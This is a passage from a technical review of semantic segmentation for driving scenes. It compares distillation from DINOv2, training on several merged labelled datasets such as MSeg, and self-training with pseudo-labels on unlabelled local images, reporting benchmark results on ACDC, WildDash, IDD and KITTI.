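Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, argue that learning from the Cityscapes labels conflicts with imitating the teacher. The labels pull the student towards whatever works on Cityscapes, while the teacher's features are useful more widely. Their method therefore separates the two into stages. The student first imitates the teacher without labels, on ImageNet and then on Cityscapes images. The method then freezes the student's backbone and trains a decoder with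 the Cityscapes labels.

They tested students of two sizes on ACDC. The teacher was the large DINOv2 for the base-size student and the base-size DINOv2 for the small one:

| Network, trained on Cityscapes labels | Parameters (millions) | ACDC average (%) | ACDC night (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large DINOv2 | 325 | 68.9 | 54.6 |
| Base size, no distillation | 107 | 47.0 | 28.1 |
| Base size, ordinary distillation | 107 | 54.3 | 33.2 |
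| Base size, separate steps | 107 | 64.6 | 43.8 |
| Base size, official DINOv2 | 107 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| Small, no distillation | 42 | 40.7 | 22.7 |
| Small, ordinary distillation | 42 | 49.1 | 31.4 |
| Small, separate steps | 42 | 57.7 | 39.3 |
| Small, official DINOv2 | 42 | 58.3 | 39.3 |

Ordinary distillation closed a third of the gap between the base-size student and its teacher, while the separate steps closed 80%. The separate steps closed only 59% of the gap at night, so the compressed model loses most in the conditions where a Cityscapes model is already weakest.

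In a test with networks trained on video-game images, most of the benefit came from separating the student's imitation of its teacher from its training on labels, and from the extra round of training on ImageNet. Freezing the student's backbone at the end added only 0.1 points, but it also reduced the computation needed for training.

Most users do not need to distil their own model, because the official smaller versions of DINOv2 are already distilled from a larger one and score slightly higher than the students that Lv and colleagues made from ImageNet weights. Their method is more useful for a design that has no official version, though it also raised the official base-size DINOv2 from 66.2% to 68.0%.

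### Training on several labelled datasets

A user can add labelled street images from other datasets instead of unlabelled web images. Lambert and colleagues combined seven datasets into one, called MSeg. Four of them show streets (Cityscapes, BDD100K, IDD and Mapillary Vistas), and the other three show everyday objects and indoor scenes.

The main obstacle was that the datasets had different class lists, with 316 classes in total. The team reduced these to 194 by merging some and splitting others. COCO, for example, labels everyone as a person, while street datasets separate riders from pedestrians. Paid workers therefore sorted more than 220,000 outlines into finer classes, which took a combined 1.34 years of work.

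The team trained the same HRNet on single datasets and on all seven, with these results in mIoU (%):

| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on the test dataset's own training images | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 77.5 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| BDD100K | 44.1 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| IDD | 30.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 22.1 | 53.0 | 53.1 |

Joint training raised scores by 24 points on BDD100K and 35 on IDD, but the training set included labelled images from both datasets. The gains therefore reflect the value of local labels more than an ability to handle new places. On IDD, adding the six other datasets gave almost no improvement over training on IDD alone.

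Classes that the Cityscapes model never learned, such as auto-rickshaws, also count as zero here, which lowers its scores on IDD and Mapillary Vistas. BDD100K has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so the model's 44.1% there should be a fair figure.

WildDash is a fairer test because none of its images were in the joint training set. On its 70 public images, the score rose from 30.1% with training on Cityscapes to 62.0% with training on all seven datasets. Mapillary Vistas alone gave 55.4%, so one varied dataset provided nearly four fifths of the gain without any merging. On KITTI, which was also unseen, training on Mapillary Vistas alone gave a slightly higher score than training on all seven (67.7% against 67.0%).

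The joint model processed about seven times as many image crops as the others, but this is unlikely to explain its lead, because training it three times as long did not improve its WildDash score.

The year of relabelling also made little difference for street scenes. The joint model scored 62.7% on WildDash without it, slightly more than with it. Matching the class lists did help, since a model that only combined classes with the same name scored 55.9%. A user merging street datasets can probably get most of the benefit by mapping the classes carefully in software.

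The joint model scored 48.3% on the hidden WildDash test, compared with 46.9% for the best earlier model trained with WildDash data and 39.0% for the best trained without it. This ranking used the first version of WildDash and predates the newer backbones. SIFR has since scored 67.6% on BDD100K using only Cityscapes labels, close to the 68.5% that the joint model reached with BDD100K labels in its training set.

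### Unlabelled local images

Recording a few thousand local images is much easier than labelling them. The usual way to learn from them is through pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as if they were correct. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Self-Training*, a team mostly at Amazon, describe a simple version:

1. Train a teacher model on the Cityscapes labels.
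2. Run the teacher on the new images and save its predictions.
3. Train a student model on the Cityscapes labels and the saved predictions together.

The teacher that labels the new footage can be the same size as the student or even smaller, unlike in distillation, where the teacher is the better model. The student can still outperform it. The teacher labels most pixels correctly, so the student learns what roads and cars look like in the new footage, while scattered errors partly cancel out. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if the teacher always labels muddy roadsides as road, the student learns to do the same.

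Rare classes need special care in training because Cityscapes has 360 times as many road pixels as motorcycle pixels, and in the pseudo-labels the ratio was in the thousands. The team therefore cropped training images around objects of each class in turn. The student scored 80.0% on Cityscapes validation images with this cropping and 78.7% without it, while the teacher scored 78.1%. Longer training on the original labels gave at most 79.1%, so the pseudo-labels added about one percentage point on Cityscapes images.

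They are worth far more on unfamiliar ones. Piva and colleagues gave two adaptation methods, ProDA and SAC, the Cityscapes labels and 25,000 unlabelled images from BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. They then tested them on three other datasets, so neither adaptation nor generalisation methods had trained on images from the test collections. RobustNet in the table uses selective whitening. The drop is the Cityscapes score minus the average of the other three:

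| Training | Cityscapes (%) | WildDash (%) | IDD (%) | KITTI (%) | Average of the last three (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Cityscapes only | 69.8 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 27.8 |
| RobustNet, Cityscapes only | 74.6 | 38.1 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 27.4 |
| WildNet, Cityscapes labels | 69.3 | 42.3 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 21.7 |
| SAC, with unlabelled images | 68.4 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 19.0 |
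| ProDA, with unlabelled images | 74.4 | 50.9 | 55.7 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 18.3 |
| Plain, with labels for all images | 73.1 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 17.6 |

ProDA gained 14.1 points on the unfamiliar datasets, more than twice as much as either generalisation method. It did slightly better than a plain network trained with labels for all the images. RobustNet improved by about the same amount on every dataset, so its drop on the unfamiliar datasets hardly changed.

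The adaptation methods used about nine times as many images, so the comparison is unequal. Piva and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because unlabelled images are cheap. Better training in general may also explain part of ProDA's lead, since its Cityscapes score rose by 4.6 points. SAC used the same unlabelled images and gained only half as much, so the choice of method matters too.

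The variety of the images seems to matter more than which of them have labels. When the labelled images came from Mapillary Vistas and the unlabelled ones from Cityscapes and BDD100K, ProDA averaged 56.8% on the three test datasets, almost the same as before. All these networks used an older backbone. Unlabelled images may add less to a backbone pretrained on web data, which already provides some of that variety.

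### The value of local labels

Training with unlabelled images worked as well as training with labelled ones on the three unfamiliar datasets, but worse in the places where the images came from. On BDD100K, ProDA scored 53.8% with unlabelled images, while the plain network scored 60.3% with labels. Labels therefore still have an advantage for a user who cares about one particular route.

Piva and colleagues also varied the number of extra images. The scores in the table for familiar datasets are averages over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, and those for unfamiliar datasets are averages over WildDash, IDD and KITTI:

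| Extra images | Familiar, unlabelled (%) | Familiar, labelled (%) | Unfamiliar, unlabelled (%) | Unfamiliar, labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 6,250 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 52.7 |
| 12,500 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| 18,750 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| 25,000 | 60.0 | 63.7 | 56.1 | 55.5 |

The first quarter of the images brought more than 70% of the total gain in every column. On the familiar datasets, 6,250 labelled images helped about as much as 25,000 unlabelled ones. But labelling 6,250 images at the Cityscapes pace would take more than 9,000 hours, so a small team would do better to record more footage and label only a little of it.

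Zhu and colleagues tested much smaller numbers of labels. They moved a Cityscapes model to Mapillary Vistas and scored it on all 66 of that dataset's classes, so the figures are far lower than 19-class scores. With ten labelled examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning reached 26.0%. Training first on pseudo-labels from Mapillary Vistas and then fine-tuning on the same examples reached 33.3%. With a tenth of the labelled images, or 1,800, the second method reached 37.8%, more than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with 3,600, so unlabelled local images can at least halve the number of local labels needed.

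Even fewer labels can be useful, as the Street View test showed with 90 images per city, but accuracy on rare classes such as buses may then drop. Keeping the Cityscapes images in the training set should help, because they contain examples of all 19 classes.

A model with a web-pretrained backbone probably needs fewer labels. Lv and colleagues trained on a sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels, about 186 images, and tested on ACDC. The base-size DINOv2 scored 62.1%, down from 66.2% with all 2,975 labelled images, but still 15 points above a network of the same size with ImageNet weights and the full set of labels. They reduced the Cityscapes labels rather than local ones, but a small team could label 186 images of its own streets in about seven working weeks.
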